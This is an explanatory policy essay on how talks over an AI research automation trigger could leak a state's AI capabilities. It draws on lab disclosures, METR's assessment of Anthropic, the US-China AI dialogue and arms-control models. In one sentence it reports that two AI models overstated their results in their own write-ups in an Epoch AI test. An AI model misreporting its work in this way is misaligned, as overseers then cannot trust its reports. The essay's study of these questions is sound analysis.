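# How negotiating an AI research automation trigger can reveal a state's own AI capabilities

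## What would be negotiated, and what could the talks give away?

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, including writing code, choosing experiments and running them. Governments have reason to track its progress, because AI that does much of the research behind its successors could speed up the whole field. Rival states may one day want an agreement about it. Such an agreement could use a trigger, which is a clause that brings agreed duties into force once automation reaches a defined level. These duties could range from a notification to an inspection or a pause in development.

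To agree on a trigger's wording, the governments have to propose specific levels and accept or refuse each other's proposals. Each delegation knows something about its own country's laboratories. The other delegation is aware of this and can try to infer what its counterpart knows from what it proposes, accepts or refuses.

Suppose two states, each home to several leading AI companies, discuss a modest requirement that each government notify the other once AI does a set share of the research at any lab on its territory. One state is "near" the threshold, meaning its most automated lab is already close to that share, and the other is "far", meaning none of its labs is close. These labels depend on the threshold chosen, so a state that is far from a threshold of 80 percent may be near one of 40 percent.

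No governments are known to have held talks on an automation trigger, so claims about what such talks would reveal rest on theory and the history of arms talks. The public record on AI is mainly useful for judging how much is left to reveal.

### The parts of a trigger definition

The phrase "AI does half the research" settles very little. A usable trigger definition has six parts, and in the example the two states might fill them in like this:

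| Part | What it settles | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What to measure | Share of research staff hours that AI replaces |
| Test procedure | Who measures, from which records, how often | Each lab counts quarterly from project logs; its own government audits the count |
| Threshold | The value at which the duty begins | 50 percent, in two successive quarters |
| Scope | Which organisations, sites and systems fall under the clause | Any lab that trains models above a set amount of computing power |
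| Exemptions | What stays outside | Safety research; classified military projects |
| Consequence | What the state must then do | Send written notice to the other government within 30 days |

What a trigger measures can matter more than where its threshold is set. Suppose a lab's staff used to spend 40 percent of their hours on coding, 30 percent on running experiments, and 30 percent on deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI now does 90 percent of the coding, half of the running, and a tenth of the deciding and interpreting. The lab is 90 percent automated if the trigger measures coding, 10 percent if it measures research decisions, and 54 percent if it measures all three tasks weighted by the hours staff used to spend on them (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.54). The lab would therefore pass a 50 percent threshold for coding or hours, but not for research decisions.

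The trigger could also be based on speed. If AI did its part instantly and people did only the remaining 46 percent, the lab would move 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, because experiments have to wait for chips and people have to check the AI's work. A speed trigger would need a threshold, such as "twice as fast", and a base year. A trigger based on hours also has a baseline problem, because it is hard to say how many human hours AI has replaced once it runs experiments that no lab would have paid people to run.

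Test procedures differ in the results they give and in who sees the raw data. A staff survey, an audit of code records and a set of standard research tasks given to the AI could each show a different level of automation at the same lab. An audit by the lab's own government keeps the records within the country, but the rival then has to trust the auditor.

The duty in the example covers "any lab", which leaves unclear how it applies to a foreign subsidiary, a data centre that a company rents abroad, or a start-up that builds on another firm's model. The AI system may also run in one country while the researchers who use it sit in another. Exemptions make the clause easier to sign, because a government can keep its most sensitive work out of it, but every exemption also allows some automated research to go uncounted.

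How hard the parties fight over these terms depends on what the trigger would require them to do. A government that would accept 50 percent as the threshold for sending a letter might refuse the same figure as the threshold for its companies to stop work. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which duty the threshold would trigger.

### What a state may want to hide

The most obvious secret is the current level of automation at the country's most automated lab, such as whether it is 20 percent or 60 percent. Almost as obvious is how fast that level is rising. A lab that went from 10 to 30 percent in six months will cross a threshold of 50 in another six if it keeps adding points at that rate, while a lab that has stayed at 30 for two years may never cross it. A single measurement would show 30 percent for both, so a state could disclose its level and still conceal its pace,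 which is the more useful figure.

Methods and bottlenecks are a different sort of secret from the level of automation, which is a single number. A rival could copy a method. A bottleneck is whatever holds back further automation, such as a shortage of chips, or AI that writes sound code but is poor at judging which experiments should get them. A rival that learns of a bottleneck knows where outside pressure would hurt.

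The talks could also reveal how much the government itself knows. Where private companies run the leading labs, a ministry may have no reliable figure for any of them, and it may prefer to hide this from the other side. Having exact and current numbers can be just as sensitive, because a delegation that plainly has them shows its counterpart that the state has some form of access to its companies' internal records.

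A state may also want to hide what it knows about its rival. If the far state's delegation insists on scope wording that fits an unannounced project in the near state, the near state has reason to think that somebody has found the project, and it may start looking for the source.

These secrets have different owners. Level, pace and methods belong first to companies, which may have kept them from both competitors and their own government. What the government knows about AI at home and about its rival belongs to ministries and intelligence services. A delegation can therefore reveal a company's secret when nobody from that company is in the room. If it bases its position on a company's advice, it can even do so without fully knowing the secret.

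### Negotiation leak and monitoring leak

A rival can learn about a state's AI capabilities both before and after the two states sign an agreement. The negotiation leak is what the rival learns before signing from the other side's conduct in the talks, including the figures its delegation proposes or refuses, the questions it asks, the delays while it consults its capital, and the experts it brings. The monitoring leak is what the rival learns after signing from the audits, reports or sensors that check compliance.

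The monitoring leak is the more familiar of the two, and it underlies the transparency–security trade-off, the problem that information which proves compliance can also expose weaknesses. Negotiators can limit this leak in the agreement, for instance by specifying which records an inspector may see, and they can refuse to sign if the protection looks too weak. No such text governs the talks that produce the agreement unless the parties first negotiate one, and each side can also learn from the other's moves in that negotiation. Holding the talks in private keeps information only from the press and third countries, because the rival is taking part.

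The two leaks also differ in what a state gets in return. Under an agreement, it accepts some exposure in exchange for the other side's compliance. If talks collapse after a year, each side keeps what it has learned about the other, but neither has an agreement.

In the running example, the duty to notify is itself a disclosure. The rival learns from a notice that some lab has passed 50 percent and, if it trusts the other side to comply, can infer from silence that none has. Neither is a leak, because both governments chose to share that fact at that moment. Through the negotiation leak, the rival may learn the same fact months or years earlier, before the state has agreed to share anything. A trial measurement that the two sides run before signing, to see whether a test procedure works, also belongs with the negotiation leak, even though it looks like monitoring, because no agreement yet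 limits what the rival may do with the result.

### Where official talks stand

The closest existing diplomacy is the dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Its public agenda covers incidents, checks on models before release and human control, but not an automation trigger. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024, followed by a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety, according to the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Days after President Donald Trump visited China in mid-May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

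On 20 September in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls stayed out of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. By the next day, Bessent had told CNBC that both sides agreed on a hotline and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (凤凰网, 2026), on the news site of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

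Xi's state visit to Washington later that week made the arrangement official. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both. In substance, both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The forum is called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese State Council's version. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

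"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had adopted the term, while the Chinese text kept the ordinary one. The difference may only reflect Trump's preference, but two governments that publish different names for the subject of their talks are still some way from being able to draft a scope clause.

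The incident channel resembles a trigger in that something happens and one government then alerts the other. Of the six parts of a trigger definition, though, little is public beyond the outline of a consequence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what kind of notice each side would give. According to Stan, the US proposal in Manhattan concerned incidents that count as national security threats, and the fact sheet does not define an incident. The national security standard gives a rough idea of severity, but two governments could easily apply it differently to the same event.

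Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that China's public summary did not list those work areas. Public materials also did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

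The same article cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. It also cited Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. Chan's suggestion assumes that the two sides can tell in advance which details are sensitive. In talks about a trigger, even the threshold a state prefers might be sensitive.

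Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese-language readout by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xi calls for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any threshold. Xi still refers to "artificial intelligence" and Trump to "super intelligence". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

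Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added, "We didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described the most concrete result a day later, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

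Washington has also set limits on the dialogue. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI, BigGo Finance reported. A binding duty with a shared threshold, even one only to notify, would have to overcome that resistance.

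It is unclear from the public record whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate session. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for it, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year, and AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce.

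## How much about AI research automation is already public?

A state can reveal in negotiations only what its rival doesn't already know, and much is already public. In 2026, several leading labs published figures on how much of their own work AI does, and Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, let outside evaluators study its records for eleven weeks. But the labs' figures measure different things, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before the evaluators published.

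### What the labs have published

Google has repeatedly reported what share of its new code AI generates. The share rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent by the autumn of 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, with human developers reviewing the output, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google also said AI agents and developers together had finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier.

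A lab can automate most of its coding without speeding up its research much overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and concluded that humans remain involved even as AI takes over some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, and that the lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

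The 88 percent and 75 percent figures are compatible, even if they cover the same code, because the same change can count towards both. For example, an engineer who tells an AI system what to change, rejects its first attempt and accepts its second has steered a change that AI wrote.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more bullish in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the self-improvement runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). "A major factor" is unquantified, so it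 is hard to compare with "no significant acceleration". A foreign analyst with only these two statements could not tell whether automation at the lab had jumped during the autumn or whether Kavukcuoglu was describing similar facts more favourably.

Labs also test new models against thresholds in their own safety policies. In its October report, Google checks Argon against capability levels from its safety framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models rated the risk from automated AI research as low. The company judged the model well below its human researchers and engineers, and said its ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". This gives a rival little idea of pace, because the trend itself could be getting steeper. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next system card, from November, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed the way the company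 handles this risk.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a true public statement can leave out. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2", which did not let readers tell whether the factor was 1.2 or just under two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. The company's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

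METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time evaluators at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024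 and October 2025.

The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace.

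AP (2026) reported the finding the same day, so any government could read it for free. Its implications for the future are much less settled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The disagreement predates METR's study. In January, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that some observers took the growing role of AI in company research as evidence that full automation was coming, while others did not.

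Chinese labs have made claims too. When MiniMax, a Shanghai company, announced its M2.7 model in March 2026, it wrote that the model could handle 30 to 50 percent of the workflow of its researchers in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The company also said that it let M2.7 revise the software around a model for more than 100 rounds, keeping the changes that helped, and that this improved results on internal tests by 30 percent. These figures cover only one team's work and one piece of software. No outside evaluator is known to have published an assessment like METR's for a Chinese lab.

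### What outsiders can measure

A rival can also test the models that labs release, as the research group Epoch AI did in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch chose a training method that people had recently invented and that two of the models had not seen. It then asked the models to invent an equally good method and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try out ideas. Each model's score was its method's gain as a percentage of the human method's gain. If the human method raised some measure by ten points and a model's method raised it by five, the model would score 50 percent.

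OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent a method themselves. An outsider who wants to repeat the test on later models will need a new discovery each time.

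These low scores are consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast. Epoch AI tested whether a model could come up with a good idea and carry it out alone. In a lab, people can supply the ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments, so the team may move much faster even though the AI could not replace it.

Most such tests set tasks where success is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises this as an objection to using benchmarks to judge how close full automation is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open-ended, unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

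Epoch AI has also tried to map the work of a leading AI company from outside. It split the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Its staff built the list from published literature and brainstorming, and they call it a first attempt. A foreign ministry could do the same with a few analysts. The ministry would get a fair picture of what public models can do in research, but not of how much any particular lab relies on them.

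### What the labs keep back

The most important gap is unreleased models, which labs use before the public sees them. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its November models, mentions that during pre-release testing they helped the company's engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations. Tests of released models therefore lag behind what the labs are using. Even METR, which had far better access than any foreign government could expect, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

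Internal productivity data are another gap in the public record. The evaluators' estimate of Anthropic's pace is public, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR disclosed that it had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR added that it could not clearly describe some of them without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

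Failed experiments are even harder to see from outside, because a lab has little reason to publish them. A list of failures would help competitors avoid repeating them and identify the lab's bottlenecks.

Companies own all of these secrets. The "other AI developers" in Anthropic's explanation include its American competitors, and a company that guards its methods from competitors has no obvious reason to give those methods to a ministry.

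### What each government can see

The US government sees some models early. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Some companies also work with the government on particular models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company first deployed Mythos 5, its less restricted model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with the US government".

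Early access to a model is still a poor guide to how much the lab that built it has automated its research. Officials can test whether the model writes good code or designs a sensible experiment, but they would need project logs and staff surveys to learn how many staff hours it has replaced or whether the lab's researchers trust its judgement. Access thirty days before release may also come too late, since a lab can use a model internally for longer than that before releasing it.

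Companies sometimes disclose more voluntarily. In December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They had told the US government first. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes statements that week from US security agencies and from eight technology companies, all urging a quick move to newer encryption. The US government can evidently learn what an unreleased model can do before the public does, at least when the companies see a danger to national security. A rise in the share of research that AI does may not seem as urgent to anyone.

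Less is public about how much the Chinese government knows about research automation at its AI labs. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm filings for certain services offered to the public. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a lab's internal use of AI to automate its own research. The rules do not give the government a measure of automation, though it may have informal ways to find out more.

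Either government could also run its own research programme, and would know far more about it than about private labs. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse inspectors access to classified AI research, which would make it hard to verify that no such programme exists. But few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if a government secretly recruited the best of them.

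All this limits what a delegation could give away, because it can reveal only what its state knows. If a ministry has nothing beyond METR's public report, its refusal of a threshold reveals nothing private about Anthropic. The rival may still infer something from the refusal if it believes that American officials have seen the redacted pages. In that case the talks would mislead the rival, which could be as harmful as informing it. The belief would be hard to correct, because the Trump administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

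### What is left for talks to expose

The broad state of automation at the leading American labs is already public, so talks would not expose it. A US delegation would reveal nothing new by conceding that AI writes most of the code at Google or that Anthropic's work has sped up. The labs keep their methods and failed experiments well hidden, but officials are unlikely to know these in detail, so talks would put these secrets at risk mainly if a company's own experts briefed the delegation.

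A delegation is most at risk of revealing a lab's exact position and its latest progress. METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a delegation that behaved as if the true figure were near one end would tell its rival something new. Published figures also go out of date quickly, so an official who has seen this month's internal figures knows something that no public document contains. METR's judgement on the models of 15 July appeared 113 days later, and a lab moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

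Each government also keeps most of what it knows about its own labs secret. Published sources leave even the rough level of automation at most leading Chinese labs uncertain. American negotiators would therefore have more to learn from a first round of talks than Chinese negotiators would, if the Chinese delegation knew how automated its country's labs were.

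## Why would it matter if a rival learned how close a state's labs are?

If American negotiators learned how automated China's labs were, or Chinese negotiators worked out where Anthropic falls within METR's interval, their government would have to decide how to respond. It could speed up its own labs, steal from or sabotage the other state's labs, tighten trade restrictions, ask for tougher terms, or relax. Its choice would depend on whether it believed the other state was near the threshold or far from it, and that belief could be wrong.

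### When the rival is right

Suppose the near state's delegation accidentally reveals that the country's most automated lab is at 45 percent, when the proposed threshold is 50. The rival's gravest possible response is an attack. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes preventive attacks, which aim to halt or slow a rival's "real or imagined" progress in AI. Attackers could target data centres, chip factories, power lines or researchers, using anything from missiles to hacking and assassination. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are so plain. Small covert attacks are harder to deter, since the attacker may hope that nobody can trace them.

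*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites earlier modelling in which a weapons programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence alone. A rival that learns how advanced a lab is and how fast it is progressing can make the same kind of estimate for AI research automation.

A rival may prefer theft to sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if a country races to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task), its rivals will keep pace by stealing from the project if their spies can get in, and may resort to force if they can't. Mueller notes that China might be content to let American labs go first and then put the technology to better use, in which case espionage would serve it better than an attack. If the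 state close to automating AI research depends on imported chips, the rival can also tighten export controls while they still make a difference.

The rival could also speed up by taking less care over safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a state down, but the level it chooses is also the probability that, if it wins, it can use the technology without a disaster that hits both sides. In a race where the slightest lead guarantees victory, the leader's best level of safety is the gap in capability divided by the states' hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 allows full safety. A gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster if the leader wins, and a gap of 0.09 gives 0.1. In this model, two states that discover they are close therefore both choose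 less safety, while a leader that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful.

Knowing the gap could make both states safer or less safe on average, depending on how decisive small leads are. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when leads are highly decisive and safer otherwise. Research automation could make leads more decisive if each advance speeds up the next, but METR's and Google's figures don't settle how large that speedup is.

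A state whose labs are close to the trigger can also benefit if its rival knows this. It can ask for more in the talks, because the rival knows what the state could do if the talks fail. Some risk-averse competitors may give up, an effect that the literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists among firms' motives for disclosing progress in patent races. A government that wants a pause at 50 percent because its lab saw something alarming at 45 percent is also more persuasive if the rival believes the lab reached 45 percent.

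A state whose labs are far from automating AI research has less to fear from saboteurs, but it may have good reason to hide its weakness, as Britain did between the world wars. The great powers were discussing limits on land and air forces, which they could not verify without inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 memorandum in which the Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal stocks of war material. Some of these had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know.

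Part of the worry was about France, which Britain had guaranteed against German attack under the Locarno treaty of 1925. If the French government had seen Britain's empty stores, it would have had reason to doubt the guarantee. Britain opposed inspection, and the powers never agreed on limits for land and air forces. In talks about AI, a state whose labs are far from automating research might have similar worries about allies that count on its technology, or about investors who have paid for its data centres. Its rival may also offer less in return for its restraint, or use export controls to keep it behind.

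The main benefit of being seen as far from automating AI research is that the rival has less reason to hurry or attack. But the state that is far away also learns about the gap, which may not calm it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of players in a race of at least five rounds and varied how much players could lose by taking risks themselves. Falling behind led players to develop unsafely. This is only suggestive, because governments have advisers and more to lose than players in a game. The result does fit a model that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, in which a wide gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals.

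### When the rival is wrong

If a rival wrongly believes that a state is close to automating AI research, it may sabotage that state's work and speed up its own. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as an attempt to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built more missiles. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000.

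A rival can overestimate a state's progress even if the state never exaggerates it. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. The error is also hard to correct. American officials took Iraq's resistance to inspectors as evidence of weapons it no longer had. But the overestimated state has more leverage for as long as the mistake lasts, which makes bluffing tempting.

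A state whose labs are close to automating AI research gains time if its rival thinks they are far from it. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, secrecy helped it avoid a race because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. But secrecy also hurt South Africa, because the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it over its refusal to allow inspections.

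A near state that seems far also risks a harsher reaction when its rival learns the truth. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then pushed the American programme forward, and the first US satellite was in orbit by the end of January 1958. In talks on an automation trigger, a near state that seems far would struggle to give a credible warning, because the rival might take its call for a pause as a laggard's attempt to slow the leader.

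### Coe and Vaynman's model

These costs and benefits help explain why states keep secret how close their labs are, but most of them also apply when the information leaks outside negotiations. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the need to check compliance can prevent a deal that would leave both sides better off.

One state might arm, and the other monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers to divide whatever the two are disputing or takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still secretly invest in arms. A successful investment is obvious at once and forces the monitoring state to offer more from then on, but a failed one may go undetected.

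Without a deal, the arming state invests whenever it gets the chance, and the monitoring state may respond with conflict. Both would save money and risk if the arming state held back in return for better offers. Such a deal lasts only if cheating doesn't pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new arms than under punishment. λ is the chance that one round's investment succeeds, and k is the cost of investing. The left-hand side is the expected loss from being caught. S is everything the two sides gain from the deal, and τ is the chance of detecting an investment that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts payoffs in the next round.

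If, for example, δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.36 + 1.44τ. The loss matches the temptation when τ is about 0.31, so the monitoring state needs at least about a 31 percent chance per round of catching a failed attempt. This minimum is the "transparency requirement".

If spies and satellites can already show whether the arming state is keeping the deal, no inspectors are needed. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked this way, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Otherwise the arming state has to admit inspectors, who will see more than what they came to check. What they learn improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. The "security requirement" is the most openness a deal can involve and still satisfy both sides. Past that level, either the monitoring state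 would rather use what it has learned, or the arming state would rather expel the inspectors and start arming.

Suppose the maximum corresponds to a detection rate of 50 percent. Any rate between 31 and 50 percent would then support a deal, ignoring some smaller adjustments the model makes once inspectors are present. If the maximum were 25 percent, no level of openness would support a deal, although both states would still prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman also show that if openness revealed nothing else of military value, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

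In the case of an automation trigger, "arming" would mean passing the threshold in secret. How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is in the same place. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found the poorest prospects for arms control where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely, which exposes other secrets. AI research automation seems to fit that description. An inspector who wants to know how much of a lab's research is done by AI may have to read the project logs, which also show what the lab is trying and what has failed.

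### When the leak comes from the talks

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states know everything about each other except whether the arming state has secretly invested in arms. Both know from the start how likely an investment is to succeed, so talks cannot reveal how close the arming state is to success. Real negotiators don't know how close a rival is, and what they learn in talks can change which deals are possible.

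How close a state's labs are corresponds roughly to λ, the chance that one more push succeeds. Suppose the monitoring state enters the talks believing that λ is 0.2, but the other delegation's behaviour leads it to think that λ is 0.3. If the other values stay the same, the temptation to cheat rises from 0.8 to 1.25, and the detection rate needed rises from 31 to 56 percent. The maximum was 50 percent, and a higher λ lowers it because the arming state has more to gain from expelling the inspectors, so a deal that looked possible before the talks no longer does.

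If the new estimate is correct, the monitoring state is better off without the deal, because the near state would have been tempted to cheat on the weaker terms. If the estimate is wrong, both sides lose a deal that would have worked. That danger is greater in negotiations than in monitoring, because the estimate rests on interpreting a state's behaviour rather than on data from an inspector.

If talks fail, what a rival learned about a lab's level of automation may be out of date within months, but what it learned about a bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips, may remain useful for years.

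### The case for letting the rival see

Some writers on AI governance think states should be more open about their capabilities. Barnett recommends that the United States and China exchange information, including the locations of major data centres and updates on internal AI capabilities. This would build trust for a later verification agreement and help each government judge whether the other was approaching dangerous systems. Without that knowledge, they would struggle to agree on when to stop.

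Openness could also help states that don't trust each other at all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which countries hold back only because their rivals threaten to sabotage any dangerous project. They think this could be stable only if each side could detect a forbidden advance and respond before the other completed it. A state that hides its progress too well removes the warning the arrangement depends on. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly identifies the main danger as the period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate.

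Katzke and Futerman go furthest, arguing that states would probably accept a relatively high risk of exposing sensitive information for a treaty against superintelligence, because a race would be so dangerous for everyone, including the winner. In a simple game they use to illustrate the choice, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. States with these payoffs would need only modest evidence of each other's restraint, so their inspections could be far from perfect.

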